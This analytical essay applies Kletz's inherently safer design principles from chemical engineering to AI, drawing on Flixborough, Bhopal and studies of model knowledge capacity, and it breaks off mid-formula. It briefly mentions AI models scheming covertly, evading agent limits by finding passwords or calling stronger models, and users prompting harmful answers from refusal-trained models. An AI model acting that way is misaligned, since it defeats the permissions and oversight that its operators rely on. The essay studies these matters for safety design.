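# Kletz's inherently safer design principles applied to AI systems

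## What is inherently safer design, and where did it come from?

Inherently safer design is an approach to engineering in which the designer removes or reduces a danger in a process rather than leaving it in place and adding equipment and rules to control it. It took shape in the chemical industry in the late 1970s, mainly through the work of Trevor Kletz (1922–2013), a British chemist who spent 38 years at the chemical company ICI. Engineers now usually sum it up in four principles: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. Before Kletz, chemical engineers knew that large stocks, toxic materials and high pressures were dangerous, but the safety consultant Robin Turney remarks in Flavell-While's profile, *Trevor Kletz*, that nobody had a concept that brought these together. Kletz developed one while working through the causes of an explosion.

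### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in north Lincolnshire, made caprolactam, the raw material for Nylon 6. As part of the process, air was blown through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors at 155°C and under high pressure. In March 1974 operators found a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. The managers had the reactor removed and the gap bridged with a dog-legged 20-inch pipe, which had been drawn only in chalk on the workshop floor. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way and the escaping vapour exploded. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official Court of Inquiry, estimated the force at 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, injured 36 more on the site and damaged 1,821 houses. The toll would have been much higher on an ordinary working day.

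Nypro had 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, nearly 1,200 tonnes, in storage that day, but according to the Court the storage tanks had no effect on the disaster. The cyclohexane that escaped came from the reactors, and Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* puts it at 10 to 15 tonnes. This smaller amount caused the disaster because it was about 75 degrees above its boiling point at atmospheric pressure. Only the pressure in the reactors kept it liquid, and it turned to vapour as soon as it escaped.

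The Court blamed the pipe, holding that the plant had been sound until a modification "destroyed its integrity", and its first recommendations dealt with how companies should design and test modifications. Kletz, who contributed to a government enquiry into the wider implications, was more interested in the plant itself. Each pass through the reactors converted only about 6% of the cyclohexane, so for every tonne that reacted, nearly sixteen tonnes of hot, pressurised liquid came out unchanged and went round again. Kletz called these "free rides" in a later paper, *Inherently Safer Plants*. At 12% conversion the figure would have been about seven tonnes. Kletz argued that Flixborough had a large inventory, meaning the amount of hazardous material present at one time, because its process was inefficient.

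The two readings are compatible. The Court came close to Kletz's when it observed that companies might often get a better return in safety from improving the original plant than from adding elaborate safety systems. But Kletz's reading has the advantage of not depending on why the pipe failed when it did, which engineers still dispute. The Court attributed the failure to ordinary internal pressure acting on a bad assembly. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a short summary by the British safety regulator HSE, leaves open the possibility that a fire on a neighbouring pipe caused it. Turney reports later experiments in which water mixing with hot cyclohexane suddenly raised the pressure by almost 4 bar. A smaller inventory would have helped in each case, without the designer having to guess the trigger. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, have no doubt that the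 bypass was the principal cause, but they note that less inventory, cooler liquid or a more distant control room would have made the consequences much less severe.

Kletz presented the argument in 1977, in the Jubilee Lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry, and *Chemistry and Industry* published it in May 1978 under the title "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Dennis Hendershot, an American process-safety engineer, recounts the lecture in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Kletz asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether they could use something less hazardous, and whether the high temperatures and pressures were necessary. The questions were timely because the capacity of some hydrocarbon units had grown tenfold in the twenty years before 1975, as Turney (2014) notes in *Flixborough*. Kletz first called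 his approach "intrinsically safer", but changed the word to "inherently" because "intrinsically safe" already had a meaning for certain electrical equipment.

### Hazard and risk

The argument for inherently safer design depends on the distinction between hazard and risk, which everyday English blurs. A hazard is a built-in property of a material, condition or system that can cause harm. Chlorine is toxic to anyone who inhales it, and no valve, alarm or training course changes that. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. A chlorine cylinder in a locked store with a leak detector carries less risk than the same cylinder beside a busy footpath, although the gas is equally poisonous in both places.

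Suppose the cylinder belongs to a municipal swimming pool. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, points out that the pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorinating agent instead. The lock and the detector lowered the risk but left the hazard unchanged, whereas switching to the solid removes the cylinder and the hazard of a gas leak. A gram of chlorine is equally toxic whatever the total quantity, but the hazard a site presents grows with the amount kept there, so Hendershot lists inventories, along with materials and operating conditions, among the things a designer can change to reduce a hazard.

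He adds that the reduction must be so fundamental to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process, which separates this kind of safety from the ordinary kind. A leak detector fails this condition because someone can switch it off, while a process that uses no chlorine gas meets it because there is none to leak.

### The four principles

Kletz's own vocabulary differs from the one in use today, and both appear in the literature.

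| Today's name | Kletz's term | What the designer does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize | Intensification | Uses less of the hazardous material at any one time | A factory makes toxic phosgene only as the next step needs it, and stops storing tons of it |
| Substitute | Substitution | Uses a less hazardous material or reaction | A helium purifier runs on silica gel, which cannot burn, in place of carbon |
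| Moderate | Attenuation | Uses the material in a milder form or under milder conditions | A plant neutralizes with a 28% ammonia solution in place of pure ammonia |
| Simplify | Simplification | Removes needless complexity | Two valves on different floors, which needed two men, now stand close together |

The phosgene and ammonia cases come from Hendershot, and the other two from Kletz. Diluting the ammonia cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel downwind by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak. In the helium purifier, the carbon bed, at −196°C, could soak up enough oxygen from contaminated gas to form an explosive mixture. Silica gel, the substitute, purifies the helium less efficiently.

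In chemical engineering, intensification means getting the same output from smaller equipment, usually through better mixing or faster reaction, so that less material is inside at any moment. Hendershot describes a chlorination process in which a new reactor, a third the size of the old one, cut the batch time by 75% and used half as much chlorine. Smaller equipment also tends to be cheaper, and Kletz admitted that much of the progress in intensification had come from the wish to save money.

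The fourth principle in the list has varied more than the others. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz gave it as the elimination of hazardous equipment or operations, with "hazardous" in brackets because he thought all unnecessary equipment should go. Flavell-While's summary of Kletz's handbook on the subject lists limitation of effects instead. The other three principles reduce the thing that does the harm, while simplification mostly reduces the number of ways in which people and equipment can go wrong, so it affects the likelihood of an accident more than its size.

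Kletz and others added further principles over the years:

- Limitation of effects means that a failure does little damage because of the design itself. Kletz's example is a reactor in the form of a long thin tube, where the bore of the tube limits how fast anything can leak.
- Error tolerance means that equipment survives faults and mistakes, as when pipework can withstand the highest pressure that would build up if someone closed every outlet.
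- Avoiding knock-on effects means that one failure does not set off the next.
- Making incorrect assembly impossible is what a connector does when it fits only one way round.
- Making status clear means that an operator can see the state of the equipment at a glance. A tank of translucent plastic shows its own level, and nobody has to trust a gauge that may be out of order.

Hendershot, in CEP, treats such additions as subsets of the main four. That makes the list simpler, but the longer list is useful because it separates features with different purposes, such as a tube that limits a leak and a tank that shows its level.

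### Four kinds of measure, on one tank

Process engineers sort safety measures into four classes, one of which is inherent measures. Hendershot describes a company that had ethylene oxide, a hazardous raw material, shipped in and stored in a large tank. The company then built a new plant next to the ethylene oxide producer and received the material by pipeline, so it no longer needed the tank or the shipments. This is an inherent measure because it eliminated the hazard of the stored ethylene oxide.

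Suppose the company had kept the tank. It could have made the tank walls strong enough to hold the highest pressure that a runaway reaction inside could generate. That would be a passive measure, which works without detecting anything or moving any parts. An active measure has to detect something and respond. For example, a high-level switch detects that the tank is about to overflow, shuts the feed valve and stops the pump. A procedural measure depends on people, such as an operator who has training and written instructions to watch the level and stop the transfer by hand. All three are called add-on safeguards, and they leave the ethylene oxide where it was.

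They also fail in different ways. Kletz compares three protections against fire. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on, and its valve may stick. Fire insulation is passive and does not have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer option is to use a material that cannot burn, which removes the fire hazard. Hendershot accordingly ranks the classes from most to least reliable and robust as inherent, passive, active and procedural, and says that this order holds "usually (but not always)". This ranking does not mean that a plant can do without the lower three, because real systems have many hazards and design removes only some of them.

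### What the approach does not promise

A design is inherently safer only with respect to a stated hazard, because every design change also alters other hazards and may introduce new ones. Hendershot's best illustration is the refrigerator. Early machines ran on ammonia, light hydrocarbons or sulphur dioxide, which were variously toxic, flammable and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers substituted chlorofluorocarbons, which had none of these hazards, but decades later scientists discovered that they damaged the environment. One response has been to return to a flammable gas but use very little of it. Some home refrigerators need as little as 120 grams of isobutane.

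The boundaries between the four classes are also blurred. A reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction could be called either inherently safer or passively safeguarded. Hendershot listed it as passive in 2004. Eight years later, in CEP, he left the question open and considered it unimportant, since an appropriate design is appropriate whatever it is called. This seems right for an engineer working on a particular vessel. The label matters more to someone who wants to know whether a protection can be removed while the hazard stays, because a thick steel wall and the absence of a chemical differ somewhat in that respect.

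The property that makes a material dangerous may also make it useful, which is a harder limit on inherently safer design. Gasoline is valuable because it burns, so a refinery cannot make it nonflammable. The refinery can still hold less gasoline at a time and choose safer equipment to handle it.

In his 1978 paper, Kletz asked that in new plants "we make a low inventory one of our aims". Until then, he wrote, designers had given inventory no conscious thought and had accepted whatever the design called for. He said explicitly that he did not want to ban plants with large inventories. Alternative processes would take time and might often prove impossible, and where a large inventory was essential, he was confident that good design and operation could keep it under control.

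Industry resisted even this modest request. It paid more attention after the toxic leak at Bhopal in 1984, but progress was still slower than many had hoped. Kletz gives the example of Higee, a compact rotating distillation machine that could halve the capital cost of the distillation equipment. Few companies bought it, because operating managers distrusted rotating machinery and project engineers would not risk a delay for a saving that was small beside the cost of the whole project. Hendershot says the best opportunities for inherently safer design come early, in research and process development, when the basic chemistry is still undecided, although he insists that it is never too late to look for some improvement.

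### A few terms from AI

Hendershot does not regard these strategies as specific to any industry, and he applies them to lawn mowers, household hot water and car air bags as well as to chlorine. Applying them to artificial intelligence requires a few terms.

A model is a trained neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function. Its parameters are the numbers, often many billions, that are adjusted in training and define how the function turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the parameters has copied the model.

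On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is a program or service that the agent can call, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. (A "narrow tool", by contrast, is a whole system built for only one task.) A permission is a rule about which tools, data and actions an agent may use, and software outside the model enforces it. An agent that sorts a company's invoices might be allowed to read the invoice folder but not to make payments. The company could later allow payments without changing the model's parameters.

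## What would make the comparison with AI more than verbal?

Many AI measures sound like Kletz's principles, but the likeness may be only verbal. Using a smaller model sounds like minimizing, and limiting what an agent may do sounds like moderating. A model's parameter count and the tonnes of cyclohexane at Flixborough can both be large, and a designer can reduce both, but it does not follow that a model with fewer parameters would cause a smaller accident. Separating real parallels from verbal ones requires an account of what a good analogy carries over and a strict statement of what makes a safety feature inherent.

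### What a good analogy carries over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), distinguished attributes, which describe a single object, from relations, which connect objects. "The sun is yellow" states an attribute, and "the planets revolve around the sun" states a relation. In her theory, people who understand an analogy carry relations from the familiar domain to the new one and leave most attributes behind. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. The analogy would be no better if both were cylindrical. Gentner calls a comparison based only on looks, such as that between a sunflower and the sun, a "mere appearance match", which explains very little.

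Gentner's systematicity principle is that people drawing an analogy prefer relations that belong to a connected system, often a causal one. The sun is both more massive and hotter than its planets, but when people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over only the difference in mass. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit depend on one another, so a change in one changes the rest, while temperature plays no part. Similarly, if someone explains how a warm house loses heat by comparing heat to water, the fact that puncturing a vessel makes the water flow out is much more useful than the fact that the vessel has a lid.

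Kletz's argument also rests on a causal connection between quantity and harm. The less hazardous material a process contains, the less harm an accident can do, whatever sets it off. The same kind of connection would have to hold for AI systems, but physical details such as pipes and toxicity would not need to carry over.

However, Gentner's theory describes how people interpret analogies, and people can interpret an analogy even when it is false. Her encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025) warns that conclusions drawn by analogy may be wrong and need checking against the facts of the new domain. It also describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked people to argue persuasively about situations analogous to films they had seen. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument, compared with only 30% when it lacked that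 resemblance. So the fact that a smaller model easily brings a smaller inventory to mind is poor evidence that the two work alike.

### The four-part test

Hendershot's statement in CEP that nobody can defeat an inherent feature without changing the process gives the test its strictest condition. Since a designer has to change something to reduce a hazard, a comparison must also name what is cut. Together with Gentner's emphasis on causal relations, this gives four conditions. A comparison between one of Kletz's principles and an AI measure holds if:

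1. It names a hazard.
2. It names a quantity that a designer can cut while the system still does its job.
3. Evidence shows that harm falls with that quantity, even when safeguards fail.
4. Nobody can undo the cut without rebuilding the system.

The clause about the job excludes trivial answers, such as making a plant safe by having it produce nothing. The clause about safeguards distinguishes removing a hazard from controlling it. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of villagers who build on high ground near a river instead of relying on dikes and walls. Their safety doesn't depend on a dike that could break and flood the village.

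A comparison that meets only some of the conditions may still be useful. It holds in part if it specifies a hazard and a quantity and meets one of the other two conditions, but anything less is only verbal. A plausible explanation of why harm should fall does not meet the third condition if nobody has measured whether it does.

The plant that neutralizes with a 28% ammonia solution instead of pure ammonia passes easily. The hazard is that ammonia is toxic to inhale. The quantity is its concentration, and the plant can still neutralize with the weaker solution. Hendershot's figures for the shorter cloud assume that ammonia has already leaked, so they describe what happens after the valves and procedures have failed. An operator also can't restore the old hazard from the control room. The company would have to buy pure ammonia and, because it is a gas unless kept cold or under pressure, install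 different equipment to store it.

Suppose the company had instead kept the pure ammonia and installed a gas detector that closes a valve. We can still name the hazard, and the detector reduces the amount of ammonia that escapes as long as it works. But if the valve sticks, the cloud is as large as before, and a technician can disconnect the detector in minutes. By the test, the detector would be inherently safer in name only.

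The condition about rebuilding needs some interpretation for software. Training a new model or replacing the old one clearly counts as rebuilding, editing a settings file clearly does not, and a short round of further training falls somewhere between. In *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, the programmer Hillel Wayne observes that people can modify software much more quickly and cheaply than physical equipment. He considers this an advantage because it makes protective controls easy to add. It also makes them easy to remove, so AI measures will probably do worse on this condition than chemical ones.

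### What is the hazard in an AI system?

Chlorine's hazard is easily identified as its toxicity, but an AI system has at least three possible hazards. Suppose a company lets the agent that sorts its invoices make payments too. The hazard could be what the model can do, such as write a convincing demand for money. It could be what the agent can access, which includes the company's bank account. Or it could be what the model tends to do, such as obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice.

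| Candidate hazard | What a designer might cut | Principle that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Its size, its knowledge or the range of its tasks | Minimize or substitute |
| What the agent can reach | Connected tools, accounts and data | Minimize or moderate |
| What the model tends to do | How often it behaves badly | Moderate, at best |

A company that installs a smaller model to protect its bank account has minimized the wrong thing, because a small model with access to payments can still empty the account. Disconnecting the account would prevent that but would not stop the model from writing fraudulent letters.

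Capability is the candidate hazard that developers discuss most. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that safety arguments for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) focus on dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build chemical or biological weapons. Capability fits the definition of a hazard well because it is built into the model's parameters. But as with gasoline, the dangerous property is also the useful one. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) notes that researchers could redirect molecule-designing systems from medicines to toxic compounds. A designer can therefore remove only the capabilities that the job does not require, and nobody can say in advance which those are for a general assistant.

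Reach is easier to count. As a junior developer, Wayne once deleted a company's live database by typing a command into the wrong window. He identifies the hazard as a command window with unrestricted privileges, and his skill and intentions hardly mattered. One remedy is a permission that forbids deletion, but someone might configure it wrongly. Another is to connect the window only to a copy of the database, so that even a successful deletion loses nothing. Wayne distinguishes such measures by the rule of thumb that "engineering controls can fail, substitutions cannot", which he admits is imperfect.

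The same difference appears in automated chemistry. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis* recommends separating capability from permission, so that a model may propose a reaction but does not have unrestricted authority to carry it out. Its proposed controls include a list of approved actions and restrictions on the laboratory's chemicals. The list only forbids other actions, whereas not stocking a dangerous chemical removes a hazard.

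A model's tendencies are the hardest candidate to classify. Feakins and colleagues cite work on scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals of its own. In that work, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1% by training the model to reason about written rules before it acts. Feakins and colleagues count this as reducing a risk, not eliminating a hazard, which seems right because a rate measured in tests is a likelihood. But a tendency can also be a hazard. Nitroglycerine tends to explode easily, and AIChE counts Nobel's dynamite, in which an inert carrier absorbs the nitroglycerine, as an application of inherently safer design. A model's tendencies, however, vary with its input, and users can still find prompts that get harmful answers out of a model trained to refuse, so a low rate on one set of tests is weak evidence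 of how the model will respond to other inputs.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who helped to found the field of system safety, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident under "worst-case environmental conditions" (quoted in Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). A cautious designer could include the model's own choices among those conditions and assume that it will eventually make a bad one. The designer would then be left to reduce what the model can do and what it can reach. This suggests that these two are the better starting points, provided that anyone making a comparison says which of them is meant.

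### Earlier attempts to carry engineering safety over

Nobody appears to have published a mapping of Kletz's four principles to AI. The nearest work starts from broader lists of safety principles, in which inherently safe design is one entry. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. A safety reserve is strength beyond the expected load. Safe fail means a system stays safe when it stops working, as an electrical fuse does.

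*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) proposes a counterpart for each group. A safety reserve becomes a limit on how far a model's performance may fall below that of the best possible model when the data differ from what the designers assumed. Safe fail becomes a "reject option", where the model declines to predict and a person takes over the case. The paper illustrates inherently safe design with an airship that contains no hydrogen. In machine learning, the hazard is that a model learns accidental patterns in its training data and then fails when conditions change, so the paper proposes using models that people can interpret and excluding features (input variables) that do not cause the outcome.

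Excluding features does fairly well on the four-part test. It specifies a hazard and a quantity, and a model trained without a feature cannot use it, so using that feature would require training another model. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that excluding features would reduce harm, and accept that it might also reduce measured accuracy. They do not demonstrate the reduction in harm, so the comparison holds in part. Interpretable models do less well, because seeing a bad pattern does not remove it. The comparison is also limited in scope, because Varshney and Alemzadeh had in mind systems that make predictions about matters such as parole or loans. A language model takes in ordinary text, which has no short list of features for a designer to remove.

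More recent work on general-purpose AI borrows the ranking of safety measures more than the idea of removing hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from an international standard that ranks inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. It then groups AI measures according to whether they act on the data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. However, where a measure acts does not determine whether it removes a hazard. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions, for example, acts on the model but may leave the knowledge in its parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines risk mitigation as implementing "controls and countermeasures", such as access controls and continuous monitoring, and recommends using several layers of them. In Kletz's terms, these are mostly add-on safeguards.

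Feakins and colleagues come closer in their work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They complain that AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong, whereas aerospace engineers can point to decisions made throughout the design. They call eliminating hazards the first line of defence but doubt that it is always possible for frontier AI. In their example, a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because its training data covered them, and the data are too vast for developers to prevent this completely. Feakins and colleagues therefore turn to training the model on human feedback, and then to further training against the harmful answers that remain.

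The argument moves rather quickly from saying that dangerous material cannot all be removed from the training data to proposing measures that control what is left. Kletz asked only for a low inventory of hazardous material, and a developer who cannot remove all the dangerous data might still remove much of it. Feakins and colleagues mention changing the early training to limit dangerous capabilities, but they do not pursue this in their worked example.

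Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the general criticism most directly in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They write that the best option is to design a system so that points of hazard do not exist, and that AI research and development "under-attend this design-level approach". They find that AI safety work instead concentrates on training models to behave, testing them for known failures and adding filters. Their own remedies are mostly organizational, such as better incentives and clearer responsibility, so they do not supply the missing design-level approach.

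### The objection that safety belongs to whole systems

Kroll and colleagues, Dobbe, and Leveson would all distrust a list of principles for designing models. They hold that safety emerges from how software, people and institutions interact, and that an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Its developers can correct the model for bias, but officers who use the predictions at their own discretion may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. Those arrests then become data for the next model, and making the model smaller or simpler would not prevent this.

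Leveson does support removing hazards, however. Her lecture notes, *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (2006), put eliminating hazards ahead of making them less likely, controlling them and limiting damage. The methods she lists for eliminating them are substitution and simplification, two of today's four principles, and she remarks that computers make it easy to build dangerously complex systems. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which criticizes the International AI Safety Report from a system safety perspective, quotes a definition of system safety by Leveson that includes eliminating hazards. Dobbe values her definition of a hazard because it gives designers more freedom to design hazards out.

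Dobbe's discussion of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 illustrates this. The car, on Autopilot, did not brake for a truck crossing the highway, which its control system was not designed to identify. Dobbe suggests making predictable scenarios like this one detectable or restricting the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. The restriction resembles running a chemical process under milder conditions, and it applies to the system in use, however good the model is.

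The objection therefore mainly changes where the test applies, rather than whether it applies. Anyone making the comparison has to name a hazard in the deployed system, including its tools, data and users. In the policing case, someone who names only the model's bias has named the wrong hazard, and it may be that none of the four principles fits the right one.

### The objection that an AI hazard can act

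Gentner points out that lining up two analogous cases also exposes differences between parts that play the same role. One such difference threatens the whole comparison. Chlorine may escape because of pressure, corrosion or a careless worker, but a capable agent may search for a way past its limits, as some did in 2026. It might find a password, write a program that does what its tools do not allow, or get help from a stronger model.

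Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes the AI researcher Joshua Achiam, who in 2021 called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. The essay, written by a member of the group Achiam was criticizing, denies that it is a mistake. Kroll and colleagues are closer to Achiam. They criticize the assumption that AI is too novel for traditional safety concepts, and they reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. But the objection requires only an agent that tries another route when the first is blocked, not malice or superhuman intelligence, and this persistence is part of what makes agents useful.

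Plants already contain people who defeat safeguards, and Hendershot's condition allows for them. An agent that looks for weaknesses makes safeguards less dependable, which strengthens the case for removing the hazard. If the agent has no route to an account, the account does not need a filter that would have to withstand every attempt to get round it.

The capability must actually be absent, though, which is harder to arrange in software than in a plant. A small model with open internet access may be able to call a large one, recovering the missing capability without anyone rebuilding the system. The condition that nobody can undo the cut must therefore also apply to the agent, using everything it can reach. Whether a smaller model meets this condition can depend on how it is deployed.

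Removing one hazard also doesn't justify dropping the protections against others. *Safe Design*, an article on engineering practice, draws this lesson from the Titanic, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying fewer lifeboats. For automated chemistry, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis* recommends an emergency stop that works independently and warns against relying solely on one generative model to approve another's actions.

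## Does a smaller model hold less hazard?

Union Carbide India Limited's pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, kept a large stock of methyl isocyanate (MIC), which it used to make the insecticide carbaryl. MIC was an intermediate, made in one step of the process and used up in a later one, rather than a product the plant needed to sell. It is a liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off a highly toxic vapour about twice as heavy as air. On 2 December 1984 more than 40 tons of MIC escaped, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), and the gas killed thousands of people.

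Several of the plant's safeguards were out of service. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* lists eight root causes, including outages of the refrigeration, vent gas and flare systems, land-use planning that left a shanty town close to the boundary, and a failure to apply inherently safer design to the storage of MIC. The storage explains why there was so much gas, while the other causes mostly explain why it got out and whom it reached.

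Union Carbide could have made MIC only as fast as the next step used it, like the factory that stopped storing phosgene. *Plant Design for Safety* (2022) notes that it could also have avoided MIC altogether by reacting carbaryl's three raw materials in a different order, naphthol first with phosgene and then with methylamine. This route is safer only with respect to MIC, because phosgene is also a poisonous gas. Industry preferred the MIC route anyway, and in 2012 the National Research Council was still assessing alternatives for a plant of similar design at Institute, West Virginia.

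### How harm grows with stock

The stock at Bhopal was held between two steps, whereas makers of nitroglycerine reduced the stock inside a single step. They add glycerol to a mixture of sulphuric and nitric acid. The reaction gives off a lot of heat and can run away and explode if the mixture gets much above 30°C. Chemistry World's *Continuous production with microreactors is not only safer but also ten times quicker* explains that in the traditional batch process, manufacturers cool the mixture continually and add the glycerol drop by drop. The explosive accumulates in the vessel during this slow addition. The patent *Nitration of glycerine* gives the contact time as one to two hours in batch processes and at least twenty minutes in earlier continuous ones.

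Time matters because the amount of material inside a process at any moment is roughly the rate of output multiplied by the time the material spends there. Suppose a plant makes 600 kg of nitroglycerine an hour. If the material spends two hours in the process, the plant holds 1,200 kg. At the same output, it would hold 200 kg if the material spent twenty minutes there, and only 20 kg if it spent two minutes. Microreactors, which run the reaction continuously in very narrow channels, reduce the amount further, and Chemistry World reports that they also raised the production rate tenfold.

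Engineers can convert a stock of explosive into a distance. The distance R at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of the mass W:

R = k × W^(1/3)

Here k is a constant that depends on the pressure chosen, such as the pressure that breaks windows or the higher pressure that brings down walls. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of distance. If a designer cuts the stock from 1,000 kg to 1 kg, the distance falls tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. The area within that distance falls a hundredfold, because area depends on the square of distance. A circle with a radius of 200 metres, which covers about 12.6 hectares, shrinks to one with a radius of 20 metres.

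Modest cuts achieve much less. Halving the stock shortens the distance by only 21% and reduces the area by 37%. Under this law, though, dividing a stock does help. CEP advises comparing one large production line with several smaller ones. If ten well-separated units share a tonne of explosive, an explosion in any one of them threatens about a fifth of the area that the whole tonne would.

The law meets the third condition of the four-part test unusually well. It applies once the explosive has gone off, so it describes the harm that remains after every safeguard has failed.

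### What a parameter can store

A comparable law for AI would relate the number of parameters to the amount of harm. Researchers have measured the first part of that relationship, which is how the amount of stored information depends on the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote short biographies of invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose the details at random, so a model could not work them out and had to store them. This also let them measure the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and all of a person's details together take about 48. They trained models of many sizes from scratch on up to 20 million such people and calculated how much each model must have stored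 to answer as accurately as it did.

Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of some four million invented people. Models reached this capacity when they saw each fact about 1,000 times in training. At 100 times, it fell to 1 bit per parameter. If seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

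Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of biographies and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two results don't really conflict, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could take from ordinary English sentences and recall, while Morris and colleagues counted raw memorized data. Both found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to size. In this respect, parameters resemble the volume of a tank more than the stock inside it, since what fills the tank depends on the training data, which a developer can filter.

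Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to learn general patterns that they could reuse. This shift has no counterpart in a tank. A general pattern can be far more useful than its size in bits suggests. For example, someone who has learned to multiply doesn't need to memorize the product of every pair of numbers.

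Parameters also differ from tonnes because every copy of a model holds all of its knowledge, whereas an explosive split among ten small reactors leaves only a tenth in each.

### Facts need room

Experiments on invented people measure how much a model can store. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026; not the Li of Allen-Zhu and Li) instead tested how much real models know, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions cover facts that nobody can deduce, such as the year a particular bridge opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted them into tiers using six models of increasing size. For example, a question went into the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not.

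He then compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in their scores, and each tenfold increase added about 16 percentage points.

Part of this fit comes from the design, because Li discarded questions that a smaller model on the ladder answered and a larger one missed. But he found nearly as close a fit on SimpleQA, a separate test of factual recall, though for only ten models.

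Li also looked at mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parameters. The models' total number of parameters predicted their knowledge better than the number in use at any moment. Similarly, a reactor's inventory includes everything in the vessel, not only the part that reacts.

Li found no clear evidence that newer models know more than older ones of the same size, as they would if developers had been learning to pack more facts into each parameter. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero.

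This study needs some caution because Li produced the first version with AI agents in about four days, and Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found serious faults in it. The code did not score answers as the paper described, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting these faults cut the estimated size of the largest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that he had released the work too early and has since revised it. But the finding about time held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made, including those that allowed separately for each developer and each model family.

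A smaller model knows fewer facts, and better training has not been narrowing the gap. It is less certain that a smaller model knows fewer dangerous facts. Smaller models tend to lose obscure facts first, and Li found that the chance of a model keeping a fact depends on how often the training text states it. A smaller model might well keep a dangerous procedure described on hundreds of websites but lose the opening date of a bridge. The loss is also gradual, since Li's fit implies that halving a model's size lowers the share of facts it knows by only about five percentage points.

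A model may also appear not to know something when it is only declining to answer. On one of the harder tiers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, whereas the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li thinks the refusals probably caused most of the drop in score, though he could not prove it. Anyone who measures a model's dangerous knowledge by asking it questions faces the same difficulty. Only a real gap in knowledge removes a hazard, but a trained refusal looks the same from outside.

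### Skill needs less room every year

Skills have behaved very differently. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared 29 open models on five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match each model's score, then divided that number by the model's actual parameter count to get its "capability density". A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

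The highest density available at time t, measured in days, followed an exponential curve:

ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B, with A ≈ 0.007

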